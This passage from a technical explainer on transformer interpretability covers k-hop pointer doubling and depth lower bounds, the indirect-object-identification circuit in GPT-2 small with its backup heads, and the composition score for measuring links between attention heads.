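Sanford and colleagues also argue that the depth must grow with $\log k$ if $k$ grows as a power of the text's length, no greater than its square root, and the layers stay narrow compared with $k$. Their argument relies on a widely used conjecture that many computers with limited memory need about $\log N$ rounds of messages to tell one ring of $N$ points from two rings of $N/2$ points.

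Some other architectures can't use the shortcut. A recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, needs either $k$ layers or a very wide summary. Sanford and colleagues prove similar limits for two ways of reducing the computation attention requires, approximating the attention pattern with a low-rank matrix and restricting most attention to nearby tokens. However, *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) shows that another such method, ANNA, which is based on approximate nearest-neighbour search, can solve $k$-hop with a depth of order $\log k$ and a width that grows more slowly than the length of the text.

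### What the k-hop models learned

To see whether transformers learn this method in training, Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks from zero to 16 hops. The texts were 100 tokens long and used four letters.

The number of hops the models could handle roughly doubled with each added layer, as the construction predicts. The two-layer model could do one hop but had an error rate of at least 10% on anything longer. The three-layer model kept errors below 1% for up to two hops. Models with four, five and six layers did well up to four, eight and 16 hops, respectively.

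The attention patterns also looked like pointer doubling. When the four-layer model solved the four-hop task, heads in layers 2 and 3 attended one hop back, and heads in layer 4 attended two hops back, as in the example above. In the six-layer model, on one 16-hop text, selected heads in layers 2 to 6 attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, whereas the construction would give 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. On the 16-hop task, the four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong, and none of its heads after layer 2 clearly matched a particular number of hops.

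This evidence is weaker than that for two-layer induction circuits. Sanford and colleagues compared attention patterns with the ones they expected, but didn't remove heads or replace what one head passes to another. Their models were also wider than the theory assumes, with vectors of 128 numbers for texts of 100 tokens. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, so shallow models may have solved the task without the step-by-step method.

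### Newer lower bounds

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves that, for every fixed number of layers $L$, there is a task that requires a much larger model with $L$ layers than with $L+1$. The size of the $L$-layer model has to grow as a power of the text's length, while the size of the $L+1$-layer model needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of that length. This was the first such proof for models with several layers that didn't rely on an unproven conjecture.

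The task is a chain of $L$ functions. It needs more layers than the $k$-hop task, where 11 layers can handle 1,000 steps, because each function needs an extra input as well as the previous result, and the extra inputs appear only at the end of the prompt. Heads in a language model can't attend to later tokens, so the positions that hold the functions can't use these inputs to compute pointers in advance. If heads can attend in both directions, about $\log L$ layers are enough, as in the $k$-hop task.

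The bound is asymptotic and does not apply at practical sizes. For two layers, it applies only when the product of the number of heads, their size and the precision is at most $n^{1/256}$. For layers like those in GPT-2 small, at 16 bits per number, that condition requires a text of more than $10^{1000}$ tokens.

In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) tighten the one-layer results in a different way. They prove that a one-layer attention-only model with $k$ heads can't solve $(k+1)$-hop, however wide its vectors or precise its numbers are. They first prove this limit for parity, where the model must determine whether an odd number of its input bits are 1.

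The case of one head and two bits shows why. The model's preference for "even" over "odd" is a fraction. Its denominator is the total attention weight, which is always positive. Its numerator $s$ is a constant plus one part that depends on the first bit and another that depends on the second. It follows that

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).$$

The model is right every time only if both terms on the left are zero or more and both terms on the right are negative, which is impossible. With $k$ heads, multiplying through by all the denominators gives products that each involve at most $k$ of the $k+1$ bits, so the same kind of cancellation rules out parity.

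The earlier bound is still needed for ordinary induction, which is one hop, because the theorem requires only one head in that case. The theorem also assumes that the model reads its answer linearly from the heads' outputs, whereas the 2024 bound holds even with an arbitrary MLP block after attention. Rajaraman and colleagues show that one layer can compute any function of $n$ bits if it has $2^n$ heads, or 1,024 heads for ten bits.

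### A trained circuit that works in parallel

Lower bounds show what training cannot find at a given model size, and constructions show what it could find, but we can't tell from either which circuit a trained model will use. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, worked out the circuit in detail for a small model with MLP blocks.

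The model has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt and can attend in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the answer one token at a time. Both have two layers of eight heads each. The decoder reads the encoder's output through cross-attention, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder.

A prompt might contain the query "B S A", the information that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and the example "A S D = pink red". The model has to infer from the example that S swaps its two arguments, so the answer is "red blue". The model correctly answered 98% of 2,000 test prompts, whose combinations of colours and functions did not occur in training.

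The main steps for the first word of the answer are as follows, with layers counted from zero.

| Layer | Attends from | Attends to | Copies | Enters a later head's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 0 | A in "A = red" | A in the question | "third" | values |
| Encoder 1 | red in "A = red" | A in "A = red" | "third" | keys |
| Encoder 1 (two heads) | pink in the example | D and S in the example | their positions | values |
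| Decoder 0 | the start token | pink in the example | "third" | queries |
| Decoder 1 | the start token | red in "A = red" | "red" | none |

The colour red carries the mark "third" because A is third in the question. The start token carries the same mark because the example's first output, pink, belongs to D, the third symbol on the left. The last head matches the two marks and copies "red". Its score depends on earlier heads' outputs in both the query and the key, as in the both-sides term, but a different head supplies each mark. V-composition moves each mark to the position where the last head can use it.

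Tang and colleagues tested this account by swapping the position information for A and B where it enters the first encoder head's values, while holding the last head's queries fixed. The last head's attention moved from red to blue, as the account predicts. Random damage to the model would not have produced such a specific change.

Tang and colleagues' pseudocode for the task finds the place number, then looks up the symbol at that place in the question, and finally looks up that symbol's colour. Doing all this in the decoder would take three cross-attention layers in a row, but the decoder has only two. The trained model avoids the extra step because its encoder has already labelled every colour with its symbol's place in the question. Like pointer doubling, this prepares many possible answers in parallel, so the decoder only needs to select one.

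These results come from one small model, and its circuit is messier than the table. The last head attends to the right token more than 90% of the time only for the first three words of an answer. Tang and colleagues could redirect that head's attention, but because several heads do similar jobs, they didn't show that they could fully control the model's output.

### When training needs far more data

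Even if a model has enough layers in principle to run a multi-step algorithm, it may be hard to train it to do so. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing intermediate steps. The models had to memorise the individual facts during training because the prompts didn't contain them.

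In the larger of two datasets, the smallest GPT-2 architecture reached 99.9% accuracy on two-hop questions after training on 20,000 questions, but only 2.5% on three-hop questions and 2.0% on four-hop questions with the same amount of training data. It needed ten times as many questions to reach 94.6% on three hops, and 100 times as many to reach 100% on four. Since the same architecture eventually learned all three tasks, its depth did not cause the earlier failures.

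Yao and colleagues traced most of the need for extra data to the number of possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 160,000 four-hop combinations for each starting person. When they fixed the first two relations, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Training on shorter questions before longer ones also reduced the data needed.

These models looked up the intermediate people one after another across the layers, and the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of hops. They did not use pointer doubling, probably because the intermediate people don't appear in the prompt, so no position can prepare a pointer for them. Yao and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that this growth may be unavoidable for such a task.

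### Writing down intermediate results

A model can also use chain of thought, working through a chain of steps by writing the intermediate results as text. Suppose a prompt says that Turing was born in London and that London is in the UK, then asks for Turing's country of birth. Once the model writes "London", the token becomes part of its input, so on the next pass it is available from the first layer at the position that needs it as a search term. In a single pass, an earlier head would have to bring "London" to that position so that a later head could use it in its query, through Q-composition.

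Chen and colleagues show that a small one-layer model can solve a chain of $L$ functions if it writes out $L$ intermediate steps, while a small $L$-layer model can't solve the same chain in one pass.

A model that writes out intermediate steps must produce them one after another, so it loses the advantage of working in parallel. For $k$-hop, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer model must write at least $k$ intermediate tokens unless it is very large. Sixteen hops would take a smaller one-layer model at least 16 tokens, and so 16 further passes, whereas pointer doubling takes a single pass through six layers. Peng and colleagues prove that for long chains of functions, the number of steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as the square root of $n/(Hdp)$.

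The intermediate tokens also have to contain enough information for the next step. In the nine-token example above, the first hop leads to B at position 8. If the model writes "B" at the end and performs induction again, it finds the B at position 8 and continues with A, but the correct second hop leads to C. Unlike a pointer in the residual stream, the token "B" doesn't record which B the first hop reached, so a model that writes its steps down would also have to write the position.

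## A circuit that uses all three kinds: indirect object identification

A simple induction head needs one link to an earlier head. GPT-2 small also contains a longer chain that uses K-, V- and Q-composition in turn. Researchers found it by studying how the model completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to".

The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is already the one giving the drink. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. They built test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order in the first clause. They mainly measured the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the correct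 name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### Following the sentence through the circuit

Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 heads account for most of its performance on this task. These heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. Counting punctuation marks as tokens, the first "John" is at position 3, "and" at 4, "Mary" at 5, the second "John" at 11 and the final "to" at 15.

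1. The previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 attend from "and" to the first "John", and mark position 4 with the token before it.
2. The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 work at the second "John". Their query contains "John", and their key at position 4 contains the mark from step 1, so they attend to "and". This is K-composition.
3. The duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 also work at the second "John", but they attend straight to the first one. Like the induction heads, they leave information at position 11 about where "John" appeared before.
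4. The S-inhibition heads L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 attend from the final "to" to the second "John". (S stands for the subject, John.) Their values include what the heads in steps 2 and 3 wrote there, so the location of the first "John" reaches position 15. This is V-composition.
5. The name-mover heads L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 also work at the final "to". The output of the S-inhibition heads enters their queries and lowers their attention to "John". This is Q-composition. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

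Suppose a name mover gives the same score to "Mary" and to each of the two occurrences of "John", and puts no attention on other tokens. It then puts a third of its attention on "Mary" and two thirds on "John", the wrong name. If the S-inhibition heads lower the score of each "John" by 3, "Mary" gets 91% of the attention.

In repeated text, an induction head that attends to "and" would make "and" more likely as the next word. That doesn't help in this sentence, but the head's output is still useful because it also depends on where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes this. The copied token might itself indicate the position, because the word after the first "John" is "and" when John is the first name in the sentence, but a word such as "went" when he is the second.

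These steps involve 13 heads, and the circuit has 13 more. L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 are less precise versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads. They affect the S-inhibition heads' keys at the second "John", another case of K-composition. The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to names as name movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers.

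### Evidence for each link

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching. This method replaces what one head sends to another with its value from a different sentence, but only along that route. Their replacement sentences had three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. If a link matters, patching it should reduce the logit difference. They let each route pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads, so an MLP block may contribute to any of these links.

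L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 had the largest positive direct effects on the logits. On average, these name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

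Four earlier heads had a clear effect on the name movers' queries. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads. To find out what information these heads pass on, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For example, swapping "John" and "Mary" in the first clause keeps "John" as the repeated name but changes where that name first appears.

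| Repeated name, according to the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference, original position | Logit difference, swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping only the position makes the model prefer "John", but swapping only the name does not. The two effects roughly add up, and the effect of position is a little over twice as large. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference as long as the distance between the two "John"s stayed the same, so the position signal is not an absolute position such as "3". Wang and colleagues expect it to be mainly the distance between the two occurrences, while *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it as an instruction to avoid either the first or the second name. The test with longer openings fits both descriptions.

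The position signal reaches the S-inhibition heads through their values. Patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads to change only the position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing only the repeated name had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. These heads probably get the name directly from the token embedding at the second "John", which would not require composition with another head.

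To test for K-composition, Wang and colleagues patched the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". L4H11 and L2H2 had the main effects. These two heads also had the highest previous-token scores in the model on random tokens, which contain no names or grammar. The researchers also tested for Q-composition into the induction heads and found no significant effect. Some of GPT-2's induction heads seem to use pointers, but the ones in this circuit apparently rely on marks from previous-token heads.

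They did not test links into the name movers' keys, because they assumed that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its position to contain much information about the task. More recent work questions this assumption.

### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness by keeping its heads at the positions where they have a role and replacing all other head outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a drop of 0.46.

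A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads or the three less precise heads, came closer, with a gap of 0.1. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. The negative heads lower the logit difference, so leaving them out can offset the effect of leaving out heads that raise it.

The researchers also tested the circuit for completeness. If it contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both with similar logit differences. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a targeted search found a set that left a gap of 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference. The sets from this search mixed heads from several classes, and one contained L9H9, L9H6, L5H8, L5H5 and L2H2. The model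 must therefore have other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

The minimality test checks whether each head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove so that removing this head as well would change the logit difference. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Removing L0H1 lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60 when the other two duplicate-token heads were already gone. The largest change they reported for the backup head L9H0 was from 0.45 to 0.41. Changes in either direction count, so a head can also pass if it lowers the logit difference. For example, removing L9H6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11 when the other two name movers were already gone.

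None of these tests removed the MLP blocks. Removing every MLP block after the first changed the model's logit difference to −1.1, so the heads need MLP blocks to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not explain what these blocks contribute.

The 87% also depends on how one tests the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) removed individual connections instead of whole head outputs, which is closer to how Wang and colleagues describe their circuit, and got a median score well over 100%. The score fell when they replaced outputs with values from a single other sentence instead of an average, and also when they ignored token positions. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so the circuit matches the model on average but not in many individual cases.

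### Heads that compensate for an ablation

Path patching had shown that the three name movers contribute more to the correct answer than any other heads. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed all three from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so someone who saw only this result might conclude that name movers hardly matter.

Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference only slightly because later heads changed what they wrote. Suppose the name movers contribute 3.0 to the logit difference and removing them raises the contribution of later heads by 2.8. The total then falls by only 0.2. An ablation measures the model's total response, including any compensation, rather than the component's contribution in the intact model. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and a head that matters only after an ablation may have done little before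 it.

In this compensation, the later heads read the name movers' output, whereas several induction heads in Singh and colleagues' model could do the same job in parallel. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the name movers change how much later heads attend to the names. The name movers write at the final "to", after all the names, so they can't change the keys at those names. They must affect this attention through the later heads' queries, which makes the compensation a case of Q-composition.

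Wang and colleagues selected eight backup heads, using an arbitrary threshold for each head's contribution after the ablation. Four resemble ordinary name movers, and the other four are more varied. For example, L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. The negative name movers also help compensate, since they lower the correct name's logit less once the name movers are ablated. L10H7 even starts to raise the logit difference. *Copy Suppression* found that the negative heads and the backup heads compensate by different mechanisms.

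Wang and colleagues suggested that the model developed backup heads because training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined one known backup head and found that removing the name movers raised its direct contribution from 0.07 to 0.21. The head was already partly active in the intact model, where it put 0.29 of its attention on the correct name.

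Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating heads always work against an upstream signal, in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on. For example, a head might contribute −0.5 at full strength, 0 at half strength and 0.5 when the signal is gone. An ordinary ablation tests only one strength, so it can't distinguish this from a head that switches on at some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength gradually.

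They could test ten heads in the IOI circuit. Seven fit a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three did not fit, and most of the evidence comes from a different task in four other models, so steady opposition may not explain all of the compensation in GPT-2. But the results do mean that a rise after an ablation is not enough to show that a model has a backup component.

Compensation also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual heads from Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal, and the same happened in models of other sizes and families. According to Ahmad and colleagues, that study traced some of the compensation to MLP neurons and some to normalization, so it need not come from other heads.

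### How few heads can do the task

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained tiny models on a simplified version of the task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker where the model must give the other name. With six possible names, there are 60 such sequences. The models have no MLP blocks or normalization, and their residual stream has eight numbers per position.

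A one-layer model with one head failed, giving each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, but one with two heads answered every sequence correctly without composition.

Two heads could do this. Suppose one head attends equally to the first two names and adds them to the output, so "John" and "Mary" get 0.5 each. The other attends to the third name, "John", and subtracts it, which leaves "Mary" with 0.5 and "John" with −0.5. One head can't do both, because it applies the same OV matrix at every position and so can't add "John" from one position while subtracting it from another.

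The trained heads roughly follow this scheme. The first head's output is close to the sum of the two names, and the second's is close to the correct name minus the incorrect one. The second head attends to the third name and also, on average, to whichever earlier name doesn't repeat. No earlier head feeds into it, so it can't detect the repeat, and the shift must come from how much attention goes to the third position.

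The paper's two-layer model, with one head in each layer, learned to solve the task through composition, although it could have done so without it. The second head could have ignored the first head's output, and the two would then have worked like the pair in the one-layer model. The paper's ablations showed that the second head instead needs the first head's output, mainly in its queries and values and much less in its keys. The first head gathers information about the earlier names at the position of the third name, and the second head attends there from the answer position, which helps to explain why the values matter so much.

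The paper suggests that composition may be easier to learn during training than two separate heads that don't interfere with each other. This remains a guess because the evidence comes from only one two-layer design.

In GPT-2's circuit, V-composition brings the position signal to the S-inhibition heads, and Q-composition then passes it on to the name movers. The two-layer model also uses Q- and V-composition, but it has only one pair of heads, so every link is between the same two heads.

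The difference in size probably comes mainly from the task. In the tiny models' task, the name to rule out is always the third one and always at the same position, so a head can find it by position alone. The two-head model reached only about 70% accuracy when trained without position information. GPT-2 has to find a repeated name in sentences of varying length, among words that are not names. The tiny models' training data also contained all 60 sequences, so their perfect accuracy doesn't show that they would handle unfamiliar names or longer texts.

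The paper attributes GPT-2's larger circuit to the pressure of learning many tasks at once. This is plausible, since the heads in such a circuit have other uses. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that most of the components for IOI also appear in the circuit for naming the colour of an object described earlier in the text. But the minimal-circuit study did not test whether adding other tasks made the circuits grow, so it can't separate this pressure from the effect of a fixed sentence format.

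### From one kind of sentence to others

Wang and colleagues used their account to predict where GPT-2 would fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out a repeated name, mentioning both names twice should cause more errors. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

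*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the original circuit on similar sentences with one or two extra mentions of "Mary". The model still chose the correct name in most cases, which simple duplicate detection can't explain.

| Mentions of "Mary" before the answer | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference |
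|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit appears to outperform the full model because the test reveals the answer. The original circuit passes information to the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", and the test replaces information from every other token with averages, so the second "Mary" can't be detected as a repeat. In the full model, the S-inhibition head L8H6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

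Nainani and colleagues then restored the connections from the second "Mary". This added ten connections to the original 110 but no new heads, and it lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. The same 26 heads therefore also work on these sentences. But the original list of connections was specific to sentences in which only one name repeats, and the tests on those sentences had not shown this.

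In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of the two names. The name mover L9H9 appeared in both groups but received very different signals in each.

When the indirect object comes second, as in the example about the store, four heads mark its position with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as the second item in a pair. L8H6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and L9H9 attends to the name because the features at the two positions match. The feature at the name enters L9H9's keys, so this name mover uses K-composition as well as Q-composition. Wang and colleagues had chosen not to examine this route through the keys. When the indirect object comes first, the feature would identify the wrong name,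 so L9H9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical check. The grouping by name order doesn't depend on the descriptions, and other work supports it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used a different method and found results that largely matched the original circuit but differed between the two name orders. So Wang and colleagues' circuit is partly an average over two mechanisms.

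In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues found that circuits differed more with the wording of the template than with the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, translations of a sentence shared many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the two names.

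In Gemma-3-4B, the task seems to be spread more widely. *Test, then Route* (2026) looked for name movers there, and the strongest accounted for only 27% of the effect of swapping the two names' roles. Three of the top ten had a copy score of zero. The paper treats this evidence as only suggestive because all the signals were weak.

A model without attention heads can also do the task. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a Mamba model with 370 million parameters uses convolutions to shift the names forward by one position and does the most important operations in its 39th layer. The shift resembles what a previous-token head does in GPT-2, but Mamba has no later head to read the result through its keys.

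## The composition score: measuring a link from the weights

Path patching, which revealed the links in the IOI circuit, requires running the model on many sentences. Looking for links in the weights is much quicker and requires no text. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for this purpose. It compares the size of the product of two matrices, one from each head, with the sizes of the matrices themselves.

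### One formula for three kinds of link

Let $W$ be the earlier head's OV matrix, the writer, and let $R$ be the matrix through which the later head reads. The score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The choice of $R$ determines which kind of composition the score measures.

| Kind of link | Reader $R$ |
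|---|---|
| K-composition | $W_{QK}^{\text{later}}$ |
| Q-composition | $(W_{QK}^{\text{later}})^T$ |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}^{\text{later}}$ |

The QK matrix has the destination vector on its left and the source vector on its right. Transposing it swaps the two sides, so the earlier head's output enters on the query side.

The two-number example used earlier to split an attention score into four terms had this QK matrix, and its earlier head wrote into the second number. If that head copies the first number into the second, the two matrices are

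$$W_{QK}^{\text{later}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their norms are 2.5 and 1. For K-composition, the product has entries 2 and 0.5 in its first column and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is 2.06 and the score is 0.82. For Q-composition, the product has −1 and 0.5 in its first column, so its norm is 1.12 and the score is 0.45. Both scores measure the size of a link, not its sign.

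Wang justifies using the whole QK matrix instead of $W_K$ alone by pointing out that a head's keys may contain information that none of its queries use. This information can't affect any attention score, so it contributes nothing to the QK matrix, although it would count in full in $W_K$. Similarly, for the earlier head, the OV matrix leaves out any direction that $W_O$ could write to but that gets no input from $W_V$.

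### An average over pairs of directions

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a gain, called a singular value. Each channel takes the part of a vector that lies along its input direction, multiplies it by the gain and sends it out along its output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. A head's QK or OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 channels with a gain above zero.

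The squared gains add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so each channel has a share of the matrix's total squared weight. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's channel $k$, let $q_l$ be the share of the writer's channel $l$, and let $\theta_{kl}$ be the angle between the direction that the reader's channel takes in and the direction that the writer's channel sends out. Wang proves that

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

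The proof has three steps.

1. Inside the product $RW$, the writer's channel $l$ passes into the reader's channel $k$ with a strength equal to the two gains multiplied together and by $\cos\theta_{kl}$.
2. The writer's input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the reader's output directions, so neither set changes the size of the product. Its squared norm is the sum of the squared strengths.
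3. Dividing by the two squared norms turns the squared gains into the shares $p_k$ and $q_l$.

In the example, the writer has one channel, which writes along (0, 1). For K-composition, the reader has 80% of its squared weight on the direction (1, 2) and 20% on (2, −1). The squared cosines between these directions and (0, 1) are 0.8 and 0.2, so $C^2$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and $C$ is 0.82 as before. For Q-composition, the reader has 80% of its squared weight on (1, 0), where the writer writes nothing, and 20% on (0, 1), so $C^2$ is 0.2 and $C$ is 0.45.

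The score reaches 1 only if each matrix has a single channel and the two directions coincide. If two heads use the same 64 directions with equal weight on each, $C^2$ is 64 × 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/64, so the score is only 0.125. If they share only one direction, but with half of each head's squared weight on it, the score is 0.5. The score therefore depends more on how concentrated the overlap is than on how many directions the heads share.

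### The chance level

Whether a score of 0.05 is high depends on what two unrelated heads would score. We can estimate that baseline by applying a random rotation to the earlier head's output, which leaves both heads' gains unchanged.

1. For any vector of length 1 and any set of $d$ perpendicular axes, the squared cosines between the vector and the axes add up to 1. This is Pythagoras' theorem.
2. After a random rotation, the vector is no more likely to point along one axis than along another, so each squared cosine has a mean of $1/d$.
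3. Every $\cos^2\theta_{kl}$ in the formula therefore has a mean of $1/d$. Since $C^2$ is a weighted average of these terms, with weights that sum to one, its mean is also $1/d$.

The shares drop out, so this level is the same for every pair of heads in a model. It corresponds to a score of about 0.036 (the square root of 1/768) when the stream has 768 numbers, and about 0.016 in Pythia-6.9B, whose stream has 4,096. In the two-number example it is 0.71, so the K-composition score of 0.82 is only slightly above chance and the Q-composition score of 0.45 is below it.

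The mean doesn't depend on the gains, but the spread around it does. Wang gives an exact formula for the variance, which in terms of the shares is

$$\text{Var}(C^2) = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\Big)\Big(\sum_l q_l^2 - \frac{1}{d}\Big).$$

The same score can therefore be unusual for one pair of heads and ordinary for another. The following results are for a score of 0.05 in a 768-dimensional stream.

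| | Equal weight on 64 directions in each head | All weight on one direction in each head |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of $C^2$ by chance | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Standard deviation of $C^2$ | 0.000026 | 0.0018 |
| Distance of a score of 0.05 from the mean | 45 standard deviations | 0.65 standard deviations |

Real heads are between these two extremes. Elhage and colleagues subtracted a random-matrix baseline, which corrects for the width of the stream but not for differences in spread. Wang divides the distance from the mean by each pair's own standard deviation.

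An untrained model is a good test of the chance level, because its weights are random. In a randomly initialised model of GPT-2's shape, only 2% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, and 2% scored more than two below it. In the trained GPT-2 small, 55% of K-composition scores were more than two standard deviations above the mean, and 34% were more than two below it.

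Training thus moves most pairs' scores away from chance, some up and some down. Counting every score above chance as a link would label more than half of the 9,504 pairs K-composed. Finding the unusual pairs requires comparing trained pairs with one another, as Wang does in the communication map of the whole model.

### Real links with low scores

A link can matter and still score below chance. Suppose a later head reads a single direction, and an earlier head writes along that direction with only 0.1% of its squared weight. Then $p$ is 1, $q$ is 0.001 and the squared cosine is 1. The earlier head's other directions are perpendicular to this one and add nothing to the score, so $C^2$ is 0.001 and $C$ is about 0.032, below the 0.036 expected by chance.

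A link may need only a narrow channel. One direction of the stream can encode whether a noun is singular or plural, while the rest of the head does something unrelated. Two heads that each spread their weight equally over 64 directions score 0.016 if they share one direction and have no other overlap. They would need to share more than five directions to reach the chance level.

A channel with a small share of the squared weight can also produce a large share of what the head writes. Suppose the earlier head's total squared weight is 1,000, so the narrow channel, with 0.1% of it, has a gain of 1. On some text, the vector the head reads has a component of 20 along this channel's input direction and of 1 along each of the others. The head then writes a vector of length 20 through the narrow channel and one of length 31.6 through all the others combined, so the narrow channel produces 29% of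 the squared length of the output. The score doesn't reflect this because it treats all input directions as equally strong. Scoring each channel separately, by splitting the matrices along their singular vectors, makes such links easier to find.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) similarly argues that a few directions with large gains can dominate the score and hide how much the two heads overlap in the other directions. It also points out that rewriting the product $RW$ in an equivalent form can change the score.

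In the two-number example, if the model has no normalization, one can multiply the second number of the stream by 10 everywhere and adjust every matrix to compensate. All attention scores and outputs stay the same, but the K-composition score falls from 0.82 to 0.20, from above chance to well below it. The composition score therefore depends on the scale that a trained model happens to have for each direction.

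### Other ways to define the score

One could instead start by requiring that a measure of composition be 1 if the reader loses nothing that the writer sends, 0 if the reader picks up nothing, and higher the more the two overlap. The rank of $RW$ divided by the rank of $W$ meets these requirements, since it is the fraction of the writer's dimensions that the reader preserves.

This works for idealised matrices but not for trained ones, where hardly any two directions are exactly perpendicular. The product of two random heads of size 64 in a 768-dimensional stream almost always has rank 64, so nearly every pair would get the top score. A usable measure has to account for how strongly each dimension survives as well as whether it does.

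Nick Turner and Jack Strand kept the Frobenius norm of $RW$ as the numerator but proposed a different denominator. They pair the reader's gains with the writer's in order from largest to smallest, multiply each pair, and take the square root of the sum of the squared products. This is the largest norm that the product of two matrices with these gains can have. The two heads that share 64 directions equally now score 1 instead of 0.125.

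This gives the score a more sensible maximum, but it doesn't solve the problem with the narrow channel. A random rotation leaves the gains unchanged, so for any given pair the new denominator changes the score and the chance level by the same factor, and a pair that scored below chance still does.

### The software bug of 2021

Chris Olah later added a correction to the paper by Elhage and colleagues because the diagram of composition scores for their two-layer model was wrong. The error came from a shortcut in a library the researchers had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices.

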